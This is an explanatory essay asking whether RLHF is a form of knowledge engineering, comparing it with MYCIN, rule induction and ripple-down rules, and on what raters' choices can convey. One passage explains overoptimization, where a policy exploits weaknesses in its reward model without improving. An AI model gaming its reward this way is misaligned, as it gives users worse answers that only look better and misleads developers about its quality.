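# Is reinforcement learning from human feedback a form of knowledge engineering, and can it exceed the judgement of its raters?

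## How do knowledge engineering and RLHF get human judgement into a machine?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their picks, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a text-predicting language model into ChatGPT, and other developers of leading language models have relied on it since.

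Knowledge engineering is an older way of getting human judgement into a machine. In the 1970s and 1980s, knowledge engineers interviewed experts, wrote down their reasoning as explicit rules, and put the rules into a program called an expert system, which applied them to new cases in one narrow field.

Knowledge engineering and RLHF are worth comparing because people can often do a thing well, or tell good work from bad, without being able to write out how. We need the details of both procedures to judge whether RLHF is a new form of knowledge engineering and whether a machine that gets its judgement from people can end up with better judgement than theirs, so this section describes the procedures first.

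### Knowledge engineering

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, is an example of knowledge engineering. It grew out of an earlier Stanford program, DENDRAL, which helped chemists work out the structure of organic molecules. In the first version of DENDRAL, facts such as carbon's atomic weight of 12 were written into the code, so adding an element meant rewriting the code. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's history, the programmers soon moved such facts into tables and noticed that a program was much easier to extend when its knowledge was separate from the code that used it. The separation went much further in MYCIN. Its knowledge base held the medical knowledge, mostly as rules, and its inference engine was a general procedure for applying rules to a case.

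Two experts and a knowledge engineer built MYCIN's knowledge base. The experts were Stanley Cohen, the head of clinical pharmacology at Stanford's medical school, and Stanton Axline, an infectious disease physician. The knowledge engineer was Edward Shortliffe, a medical student who had discovered AI through a computer science course. He turned what the experts told him into rules the program could run. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum seems to have coined the term "knowledge engineering" for this work, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* defines as mapping an expert's knowledge into a program's knowledge base. The doctors who would eventually consult MYCIN wrote none of its rules.

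The interviews started badly because Cohen and Axline were not used to analysing their own reasoning. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* calls it "totally useless" to have asked them for everything they knew. Discussing particular difficult patients worked better. The engineers pressed the doctors to justify each question they would ask and each decision they would make, and this produced single facts, each small enough to write as one if-then rule. The doctors could easily read and criticise these rules. Shortliffe also kept a prototype running, so the doctors quickly saw the consequences of what they had said at the last meeting.

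A typical result is RULE036, which van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints both as program code and in English. Under this rule, if a bacterium is gram-negative (a standard laboratory stain does not hold in it), is rod-shaped, and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

The 0.6 is a certainty factor, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team had to invent it because the doctors kept describing their inferences with phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", which a plain if-then rule can't express. Most of the numbers combine how likely a conclusion is with how dangerous it would be to ignore, so they are not quite probabilities. For example, the rule that suggests treating burn patients for *Pseudomonas* carries extra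 weight because that organism is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics.

Entering a rule took a short exchange at the keyboard. In an example from 1974, the engineer types the three conditions of RULE036 in stylised English and adds two more, that the organism came from the blood and that it probably entered the body through the gut. The conclusion is again *Bacteroides*. The program requests a certainty from 1 to 10, the engineer enters 9, and the program prints the whole rule in its own wording for approval, now with a strength of 0.9. The experts sometimes found these numbers hard to choose. *Knowledge Engineering* reports that some wanted to look at similar rules first, to judge whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker.

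During a consultation, the inference engine works backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it retrieves every rule whose conclusion concerns identity, including RULE036, and checks the conditions. If it needs the organism's shape and doesn't have it, finding the shape becomes a new goal with its own rules. If the rules don't supply a fact, the program prompts the doctor for it, and if the doctor can't answer, the program ignores the rule that needed the fact.

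The engine carries uncertainty from one rule to the next by simple arithmetic. It takes the certainty of a rule's least certain condition and multiplies it by the rule's own certainty factor. If a doctor is sure of everything except that the infection entered through the gut, and gives that answer a 6 out of 10, the 0.9 rule yields 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. When two rules support the same conclusion with positive strengths X and Y, the engine combines them as X + Y(1 − X), which moves the total towards 1 but never past it. Strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, combine to 0.8.

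In one sample consultation, for a 55-year-old man with a gram-negative rod in his blood, the program listed four candidate organisms and recommended one drug, gentamicin, with a dose. The doctor could type WHY at any question to see the rule that required the answer.

Most of the labour went into correction. Once the team had settled the basic concepts, the work became a loop:

1. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
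2. The engineer changes the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to check that they still come out right.
4. If any of them goes wrong, the engineer discusses it with the expert, and they return to the first step.
5. The expert tries the program on new cases until a fault appears.
6. A fault sends them back to the first step; a substantial number of cases without one ends the work.

The team kept a library of test cases and ran them in batches overnight, but still came to see the slowness of this loop as one of the main problems in building an expert system. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes a program of 200 rules in 1975; by 1978 it had almost 500. Some of the medicine never fitted the rule format. The final step, choosing among drugs, was first written in ordinary code, and a later rewrite still needed a conventional algorithm to propose treatments,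 which the rules then evaluated.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. For cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a suitable formula, and a rough one tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used these examples in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to motivate learning the reward from people's choices instead. Others had tried this on small problems, but the 2017 version worked with modern neural networks and is the main ancestor of RLHF as developers now practise it.

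The raters were contractors with no relevant expertise. Each read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The contractor marked which clip was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't be compared. Each judgement took three to five seconds. A neural network learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. The agent (the program controlling the robot or playing the game) trained to maximise the predicted score, and clips of its latest behaviour went back to the contractors. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, which people recognise at once but is hard to define in a reward formula.

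OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard form of RLHF for language models in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained several such models, gives the order of its steps and their sizes.

Pretraining comes first. A neural network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Lambert gave one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had also been through the later training stages, answered the same prompt in two sentences.

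The first of those later stages is fine-tuning on demonstrations. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. InstructGPT used around 10,000 examples. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and some basic skills, but good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is rarely one correct answer to write out.

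Comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one, and the next stage relies on this. The model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a rater picks the best. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives a real example from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The question, both answers and the rater's choice enter the training data.

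A reward model learns from many thousands of such records; InstructGPT's drew on 33,000 prompts. It is usually a language model with its last layer removed and replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward *r*, for a given request and answer. No rater ever supplied such a number, so the training needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

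$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.5 and answer B a score of 1.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

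Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater in the example picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training barely changes the scores. If the rater picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the two scores closer together. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction. A score of 2.5 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

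The formula also allows for inconsistent raters, since even a clearly better answer sometimes loses. But under Bradley-Terry the chance of a wrong pick shrinks towards zero as the gap in quality grows, whereas real people occasionally make mistakes even in obvious cases. Christiano and colleagues therefore also assumed that one in ten of the raters' choices was random.

Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to use. The language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each complete answer, and the algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. No person needs to read these answers. The quantity that training maximises has two parts:

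$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers *y* that the policy π writes to prompts *x*. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the model as it stood after the demonstrations. The drift is measured by *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, we divide the probability of each answer the policy now writes by that answer's probability under the starting model, then average the logarithms of those ratios. If the policy's answers are typically 20 times as probable as they were under the starting model, the divergence is about 3. If β, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3, so the change is an overall improvement only if it raises the average reward by more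 than that.

The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgement. Liu and colleagues explain that a policy trained to maximize the score without a penalty may move far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better, a failure known as overoptimization. Keeping the policy near the starting model limits the damage but also limits how much training can change it, so developers have to tune β.

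### The raters and what they see

Most of the human feedback data behind the popular models comes from professional workforces, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook. Specialist vendors recruit and manage the raters. The developer and vendor agree on written instructions, often intricate documents full of priorities and corner cases, and the vendor delivers the judgements in weekly batches. A small contract might last six weeks and cost around $500,000. Some feedback also comes from the public. Chat products show users two answers and let them choose, or offer a thumbs up and a thumbs down, and developers may train on these responses or use them only to compare models.

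A rater typically sees a conversation and two possible next replies, and marks a point on a scale that might run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Five-point scales are common. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used eight points, an even number, which rules out ties. Some interfaces also collect notes or an overall rating of the conversation. Much of this detail is lost because Anthropic and other developers reduced the scale to a simple A or B before training the reward model. The preferred reply may still be wrong, since when both replies are wrong the rater's task is to pick the less bad one.

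### RLHF in 2026

In 2022 and early 2023, these steps were more or less all of post-training, which is everything done to a language model after pretraining. By late 2026, Lambert describes RLHF as "just one piece" of it. Rewards now also come from rubrics and automatic checks, as well as from raters' comparisons. A rubric is a written list of criteria that another model usually uses to score each answer. Rewards from automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical result with the known answer, are called verifiable rewards.

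Published training recipes combine preference data and verifiable rewards in different proportions. Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. By contrast, most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used verifiable rewards, and reward models trained on preferences were added in the last stage to improve its behaviour on general requests. AI models also make many of the comparisons that human raters once made. The leading companies have not made public how they now divide that work between people and machines.

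## Is RLHF a form of knowledge engineering?

Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, described knowledge engineering as the art of applying AI research to hard practical problems that need an expert's knowledge. RLHF would fit this loose description. Feigenbaum also listed the technical problems of acquiring the knowledge, representing it, and using it to construct and explain lines of reasoning. RLHF acquires judgement from people and represents it in a reward model, but it has no counterpart to explaining lines of reasoning, because the standard training data record the raters' choices and not their reasons.

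### Point by point

| | Knowledge engineering (MYCIN) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| What people supply | If-then rules, with strengths | Choices between answers |
| Who supplies it | A few experts | Many contractors, sometimes users |
| Who translates it | A knowledge engineer | A training algorithm |
| Where it ends up | A separate knowledge base | The weights of the reward model, then of the policy |
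| How people correct it | Read the rule, change it, rerun old cases | Collect more choices and train again |
| What happens to conflicts | Engineer and experts discuss the rule | The reward model fits the proportion of votes |
| What happens on unfamiliar cases | Often no rule applies | The policy usually answers anyway |

The biggest practical difference is that nobody in RLHF translates the raters' reasons into rules. Shortliffe had to understand a doctor's reason well enough to write it as a rule, which the doctor could then read and dispute. If a reward model starts giving higher scores to long answers when the raters cared about accuracy, there is no written rule to check, so developers have to find the mistake by testing the model's behaviour.

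Expert systems had readable rules, but they also lost reasons, because they did not record why the rules held. When Clancey tried to reuse MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, he found that the program contained neither the experts' general approach to diagnosis nor their understanding of the rules. A student could read that a gram-negative rod that grows without oxygen may be *Bacteroides*, but the program could not explain why.

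RLHF also handles disagreement differently from knowledge engineering. A knowledge engineer who hears two incompatible rules has to take them back to the experts or pick one. In RLHF, the incompatible choices all go into the same training set. If seven raters in ten prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all ten raters were unsure and each picked A 70% of the time, so the scores don't show whether raters disagreed with one another or were individually uncertain. Developers do settle some conflicts in advance through their written instructions to raters, which are rules of a kind.

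MYCIN may reach no conclusion on an unfamiliar case, whereas a reward model scores any text, including text unlike anything the raters saw. But expert systems could also give answers on cases outside their field. *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* describes an attempt to make such a program flag cases beyond its competence and request help, since even a program that performs well can be wrong without warning.

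Some evidence suggests that reasons carry over to new situations better than bare judgements do. In *Decision Rule Elicitation for Domain Adaptation*, Nikitin and Kaski (2021) trained a classifier to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, then tried it on reviews of other things, such as jewellery and electronics. Ten participants wrote 281 short rules for it, many based only on whether a phrase was present. On most topics the classifier did better with these rules than with labels as feedback. In a simulation, labels corrected the classifier on the new data but reduced its accuracy on the old data from nearly 100% to zero. Rules brought its accuracy on the new data to 88% without reducing its accuracy on the old data. This is weak evidence about language models, because the classifiers were simple and the simulated data were built so that the old pattern would fail completely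 on the new cases.

### The acquisition bottleneck

A better argument for grouping the two methods together is that both need more expert human judgement than is available. In 1977, Feigenbaum called this shortage "the bottleneck problem of applied artificial intelligence" (quoted in Michie, 1985, *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*). It became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and writers usually cite either Feigenbaum or *Building Expert Systems*, a 1983 book by Hayes-Roth, Waterman and Lenat.

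Donald Michie, who ran an AI laboratory in Edinburgh, estimated that nearly ten years of knowledge engineering had produced no more than about ten systems that earned money. He thought this was because experts can put only part of their skill into words. If that part were as large for complex skills as for simple ones, extracting the knowledge would be slow but possible. His laboratory tested this and concluded that experts' ability to explain what they know declines quickly as the task gets harder.

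RLHF also has a bottleneck, as the price of rating contracts suggests, but not quite the same one. Michie's experts were available and willing but still couldn't supply the rules. A rater can choose the better response, sometimes within seconds, without being able to explain the choice. Developers run short of money and qualified people instead. With more money they can buy more judgements, at least until the work becomes too hard for anyone they can hire. The bottleneck therefore only partly supports the comparison with knowledge engineering.

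In *BC Protocol*, Zou and Xu (2026) object that RLHF yields a ranking of A over B without the reasons A is better. To get those reasons, they propose bringing back the interviewer by pairing an expert with a knowledge engineer. They place this method between 1980s knowledge elicitation and the data needs of language models. The expert and engineer discuss one of the expert's decisions as equals. The engineer knows the field well enough to follow but not to fill in the gaps, and asks a question whenever the expert skips a step. For the most demanding questions, the engineer changes one of the expert's unstated assumptions and asks what the conclusion would then be.

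Afterwards someone transcribes the recording, cuts it into single judgements, and removes the small talk and the engineer's prompts, but keeps the expert's hesitations and self-corrections. Each sample is a chain of thought, a passage of written-out reasoning that a language model can train on directly. An hour of talk gives 10 to 20 samples. In the 1980s, knowledge engineers would have turned the same interviews into if-then rules.

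Zou and Xu tested the method on judgements about plots in detective and mystery fiction. One expert produced 20 chains of thought in dialogue and 20 by writing alone, and three AI models scored all 40 from 1 to 5 with the origin hidden. The dialogues scored much higher on naturalness, 4.80 to 1.30, but the scoring guide defined naturalness by traces of trial and error, hesitation and self-correction, which are deliberately kept in the transcripts and left out of polished writing. On the measure closest to the method's purpose, how fully the expert's unstated premises were made explicit, the dialogues scored 2.85 and the solo writing 2.88. Differences in completeness and counterfactual reasoning were small enough to be due to chance, and the solo writing scored higher on information density, 4.07 to 3.02.

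Zou and Xu themselves served as the engineer and the expert in this test. They showed that their dialogues read like someone thinking, but they trained no model on the samples, so the test doesn't show whether the dialogues would get more of an expert's knowledge into a model.

### Does feedback add knowledge or select it?

The most serious objection to calling RLHF knowledge engineering is that raters supply hardly any knowledge and only select among things the model can already do. An expert system contains only what people put into it, whereas RLHF starts from a model that has already learned from much of the web. Without MYCIN's rules, its inference engine can't diagnose anything, but a language model without RLHF still has the facts, as the awkward Llama answer about the president in 2006 showed.

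The objection is mostly right about facts. In the example about South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa's name came from a model, not the rater. If both answers had named Jacob Zuma, choosing between them could not have supplied the right name.

Zou and Xu also cite LIMA, a 2023 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. It performed about as well as models trained on tens of thousands of crowdsourced ones. Zou and Xu take this to mean that the quality of examples matters more than their number. The result also suggests that the model had most of its ability before fine-tuning, since 1,000 examples can cover very little of what such a model can discuss. LIMA bears on RLHF only indirectly, however, because it used demonstrations rather than raters' choices.

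The mathematics of RLHF also describes a kind of selection. The policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Ideal training multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows with the answer's score. An answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, but the factor can be huge. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. If the starting model wrote the higher-scoring answer once for every 10,000 times it wrote the other, the trained policy would write it more than twice as often as the other, which most users would call a new ability.

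Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from scratch, with no pretrained model to select from. The raters could not have worked out the forces to apply at each joint. The training program found the movements by trial and error, with each round of the raters' choices favouring slightly better attempts. Repeated selection like this can build a skill that neither the raters nor the starting model had.

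So the selection view fits facts better than it fits standards. Raters mainly add information about which of two possible answers is more helpful, more tactful or less risky. Pretraining helps here too, since the reward model starts as a language model and has already learned from a great deal of text about tact. But raters still have to show it how much tact should count against, say, brevity. Knowledge engineering also involved this kind of weighing, as in the extra strength of MYCIN's *Pseudomonas* rule.

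### Learning rules from experts' examples

Unlike MYCIN, RLHF relies on choices without reasons, but so did some other work of the expert-system era. By the mid-1970s, some researchers had stopped relying on experts for the rules. Meta-DENDRAL, an extension of DENDRAL, used examples to learn rules for interpreting chemical measurements (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). Michie came to prefer this approach because experts train apprentices mostly by presenting a well-chosen series of cases rather than reciting rules. Having a program work out rules from classified cases became known as rule induction.

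Ross Quinlan wrote one of the best-known programs for it, ID3, after trying an exercise that Michie had set for a class at Stanford in 1978. ID3 starts from a list of cases, each described by the same attributes and marked as a positive or negative example. It finds the attribute that best separates the positives from the negatives, splits the cases by that attribute, and repeats this within each group until each group contains only positives or only negatives. The result is a decision tree, which a person can read.

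The standard evidence for rule induction came from a study at the University of Illinois, where Ryszard Michalski and colleagues built two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. They wrote one set by interviewing Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist who specialised in soybeans. A learning program, AQ11, produced the other from descriptions of 307 diseased plants, each with 35 attributes and a diagnosis. Michie reports that Jacobsen's rules correctly diagnosed 83% of 376 new plants, while the learned rules correctly diagnosed all but one, or more than 99%. Jacobsen revised his rules and raised their accuracy to 93%, then adopted the learned rules as his own reference material.

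*A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) reported on a later version, PLANT/ds, which covered 17 diseases and used 41 attributes. The pathologists' rules gave 80% of the weight to important signs and 20% to confirming ones. For powdery mildew, the important signs were an outbreak in August or September, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface of the leaf. The confirming signs were dry weather and a normal or high temperature. A plant with all the important signs and one of the two confirming ones scored 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The program diagnosed the highest-scoring disease, listed any others within 0.2 of it as alternatives, and dropped diseases below a minimum score.

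The learned rules were plain lists of symptoms with no such weighting, and some were short. One of the two lists for diagnosing purple seed stain required only normal leaves, abnormal seeds and normal seed size.

| Test | Expert-written rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1976, 376 plants: correct | 83%, then 93% after revision | over 99% |
| 1983, 340 cases: first diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
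| 1983, 340 cases: correct disease listed | 96.9% | 100% |
| 1983, 340 cases: no diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

In the 1983 figures, the written rules nearly always put the right disease on the list but failed to put it first in about a quarter of cases. The pathologists could say which symptoms mattered, but they seem to have had more trouble saying how much each one mattered.

This compared two ways of getting pathologists' knowledge into a program, and learning rules from their diagnoses worked better than using their explanations. The learned rules depended on those diagnoses, so this was not a contest between a machine and the pathologists.

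The study has weaknesses. Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy* that AQ11 also used background knowledge from the experts, so Michie went too far in describing the system as built only from examples. The number of diseases is also uncertain. Michie gives 19, but Mooney (1990) notes in *why various soybean databases* that the 1980 paper covers only 15.

Marion Edwards could not reproduce the published results for the experts' rules, perhaps partly because the public copy of the data differs from the original. Her notes, which Bloedorn passed on to the keepers of that copy in *Soybean data explanation* (1992), also show that one expert-written rule required below-normal rain for a root disease, although all ten cases in the public data had above-normal rain. If the written rules contained slips like that, some of the gap comes from careless transcription rather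 than from knowledge that the pathologists couldn't express.

Ben-David and Mandel ran a cleaner but much smaller comparison. Business students graded up to 100 imaginary lecturers based on four attributes, such as teaching method and attitude to students, then tried to write rules to reproduce their own grades. Most finished the grading in under 20 minutes but needed more than an hour to write the rules. Only 14 of the 39 who did the grading completed the rules to their own satisfaction.

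For each of the 14 students, a neural network learned from 70% of the grades and predicted the rest. Its average squared error was 0.319, against 1.269 for the students' rules, and its error was lower for every student. The rules were first drafts by people with no special expertise, whereas MYCIN's experts revised theirs for years. Still, the students were trying to describe judgements they had just made.

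B. P. Bloomfield, a critic of rule induction, asked why experts who can't explain their expertise should be any better at providing good examples. In *Some comments on rule induction*, Bratko and Michie replied that experts' being better at this was a regular finding, not an assumption, and cited the soybean study. Michie declared that he was a director of the company that supplied Expert-Ease, the induction package Bloomfield had criticised. Bratko and Michie conceded that no learned rule can go beyond the attributes that people supply. Bloomfield had used Expert-Ease to recognise points on the line *x* = *y*, and the rule it produced was clumsy because nobody had supplied an attribute for whether *x* equals *y*.

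RLHF largely removes that limit. A reward model takes in the whole text of a request and an answer, and the network forms its own attributes in training. The drawback is that nobody can read what the model has learned, judge it better than their own rules and start using it, as Jacobsen did with the soybean rules.

### Correcting a program case by case

Rule induction usually starts from a finished collection of cases, whereas in RLHF people react to what a model has just produced. The nearest ancestor of that approach is ripple-down rules, a method Compton and Jansen introduced in 1988. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces the method to frustration with Garvan ES1, an expert system that added clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports. Garvan ES1 was one of the first four medical expert systems in routine use, and its engineers had to maintain it for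 years.

Compton and Jansen concluded that experts justify their conclusions but never really explain how they reach them, and that the justification depends on the case in front of them. If so, experts don't have the general rules that an interviewer asks for.

In a ripple-down system, the expert looks at a case together with the program's conclusion. If the conclusion is wrong, the expert enters the right one and picks a feature that distinguishes this case from the earlier case that prompted the faulty rule. In Richards's example, the program has a rule that an animal that croaks is a frog, and then it gets a toad, which also croaks. The expert enters "toad" and picks a difference, such as its short back legs. The program attaches this to the frog rule as an exception. It never deletes the old rule, and it still classifies the original frog as a frog because the exception doesn't apply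 to it.

Much of this resembles RLHF. The expert responds to the program's output, no engineer has to interpret the response, and each correction takes little effort. PEIRS, the first such system in routine use, also worked in pathology, and Richards credits the approach with commercial success that many other expert systems never had.

But with ripple-down rules, the expert gives a reason for each correction, and its effect stays local. RLHF raters choose between answers without giving a reason, and the update changes weights that the model also uses for other answers, so improving some answers can make others worse. Developers can test for this, but RLHF itself does nothing to prevent it. Ripple-down rules also require experts to compare each new judgement with an earlier one and justify the difference. Richards argues that this catches inconsistencies that arise when tired people label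 a large batch of cases in advance. RLHF raters also work in batches, and the usual interface doesn't show them their earlier decisions.

### Where the label fits

RLHF is a form of knowledge engineering if the term includes the kind of work Michalski, Michie and Compton did, in which experts judged cases and a program generalised from their judgements. RLHF does the same with neural networks and far more cases. It isn't a form of knowledge engineering if the term means only eliciting rules and writing them down. The broader sense is useful because it draws attention to decisions that are easy to overlook when the work looks like data collection: who counts as an expert, which cases the experts see, and what to do when they disagree. Knowledge engineers had to make these decisions, and so do the people who write instructions for raters.

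The term "knowledge engineering" is misleading when it suggests that RLHF produces a knowledge base that someone could open and repair. A doctor who distrusted MYCIN's advice could type WHY and read the rule behind it. When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the same policy generates the explanation, which may not describe what produced the answer. The term also overstates how much of the model's knowledge comes from the raters rather than from pretraining.

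## How much of what raters know can their choices convey?

An RLHF rater usually contributes only choices, so whatever the rater knows has to reach the model through them. One advantage of choices is that raters can draw on knowledge they can't put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, starting from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (Smith, 2003, *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*). For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

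### Experts without rules

In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart used a similar idea against expert systems. They compared knowledge engineers to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro for a rule that separates pious acts from impious ones and got only examples. Feigenbaum had the same trouble with his experts. They would accept a rule he suggested, then add that anyone who had seen enough patients or rocks would know it wasn't true. At that point, he complained, knowledge "threatens to become ten thousand special cases".

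Feigenbaum thought the rules were still in the expert's mind but had become automatic, like the steps for tying a shoelace. If so, a patient interviewer might recover them. The Dreyfus brothers thought experts had stopped using rules. A learner driver follows the rule to change into second gear at ten miles an hour. With practice, the driver changes gear when the engine sounds as if it is racing, and no description of that sound can replace hearing it. Eventually the driver just sees what to do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) write in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* that an expert can still recall and follow the old rules, but then performs as haltingly as a beginner. On this view, an interviewer who presses an expert for rules will mostly get the ones that beginners use.

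It is hard to test which side was right, because both expected experts to struggle with the interviewer's questions. RLHF doesn't depend on the answer, since a rater who compares two letters of condolence can use whatever skill they have, whether or not it consists of rules, and report only the result. Given enough of these choices, a reward model can find regularities in them that the rater could never have written down.

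### Mistaken reasons

People's explanations of their own judgements can also be wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

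In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and the other half coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They claimed that these traits had made them dislike him, but their dislike had lowered their opinion of the traits.

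Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a judgement come up with a plausible cause, as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual one. In several studies, people who had only read a description of the situation made predictions that closely matched participants' explanations. Such explanations can still be right, especially when the real cause is obvious.

The stockings study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they conceded that some shoppers may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the shoppers may have judged the stockings one after another from left to right, so position itself need not have been the cause. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the study concerns people's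 knowledge of what caused a decision, not their awareness of making it. That distinction may answer the study's challenge to introspection, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know the causes to predict the next choice.

All this favours collecting choices, since a choice doesn't depend on how the rater explains it. But a choice can reflect influences that the rater would reject. A reward model trained on the shoppers' choices, with each pair's position as an input, would learn to score the right-hand pair higher. Developers can cancel out the effect of position by showing answers in random order, but this doesn't work for features of the answers themselves, such as length or a confident tone.

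### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a single yes or no. A doctor who can state a rule in one sentence would need at least ten choices to single it out from a thousand candidates, even if she never made a mistake and each choice eliminated half of the remaining candidates.

A choice also doesn't convey the rater's reason for it. If the preferred answer is shorter, more polite and more accurate, any of these could explain the preference, and the reward model needs other comparisons to tell them apart. Dreyfus and Dreyfus illustrate the danger with a story they call a legend. In it, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees, and it worked well on photographs held back from training but failed on new ones. Someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those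 without on a cloudy one. The network had learned to detect shadows, and more photographs from the same two days would not have corrected this.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus concluded from such cases that a network would need the human brain's size, structure and socialisation to generalise as people do. That now looks too strong, because reward models start from language models that have already learned many human distinctions from text. They are therefore less likely to rely on a feature people would ignore, such as shadows. But they can still learn the wrong human distinction, such as favouring politeness when the rater cared about accuracy.

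A single choice also leaves out how strong the preference was. The Bradley-Terry formula estimates strength from how consistently raters choose one answer over the other, which isn't the same as how much the difference matters. Suppose every rater prefers an answer with one fewer spelling mistake, and also prefers an answer that gives a safe dose of a drug to one that gives a fatal dose. Both votes are unanimous, so they don't show that the second preference matters far more. Raters can convey this only if the developer asks how strong their preference is and keeps their replies.

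Finally, a choice can't reflect a flaw that doesn't affect the rater. If a rater overlooks a wrong date in an otherwise excellent answer, the rater will still choose it, and nothing in the data will mark the date as wrong. A written explanation might at least have shown that the rater never checked the date.

### Knowledge that people can state

Relying on choices also makes less sense when people can say what they know. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati made this complaint about AI in general in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021. He accepted that faces and voices were best learned from examples, because nobody can state how to recognise them. But he thought researchers had come to treat all knowledge as tacit. He cited a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple, and reports of companies that turned their written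 procedures into data so that a model could learn them. He compared this to a new employee who insists on learning how the company works by watching instead of being told.

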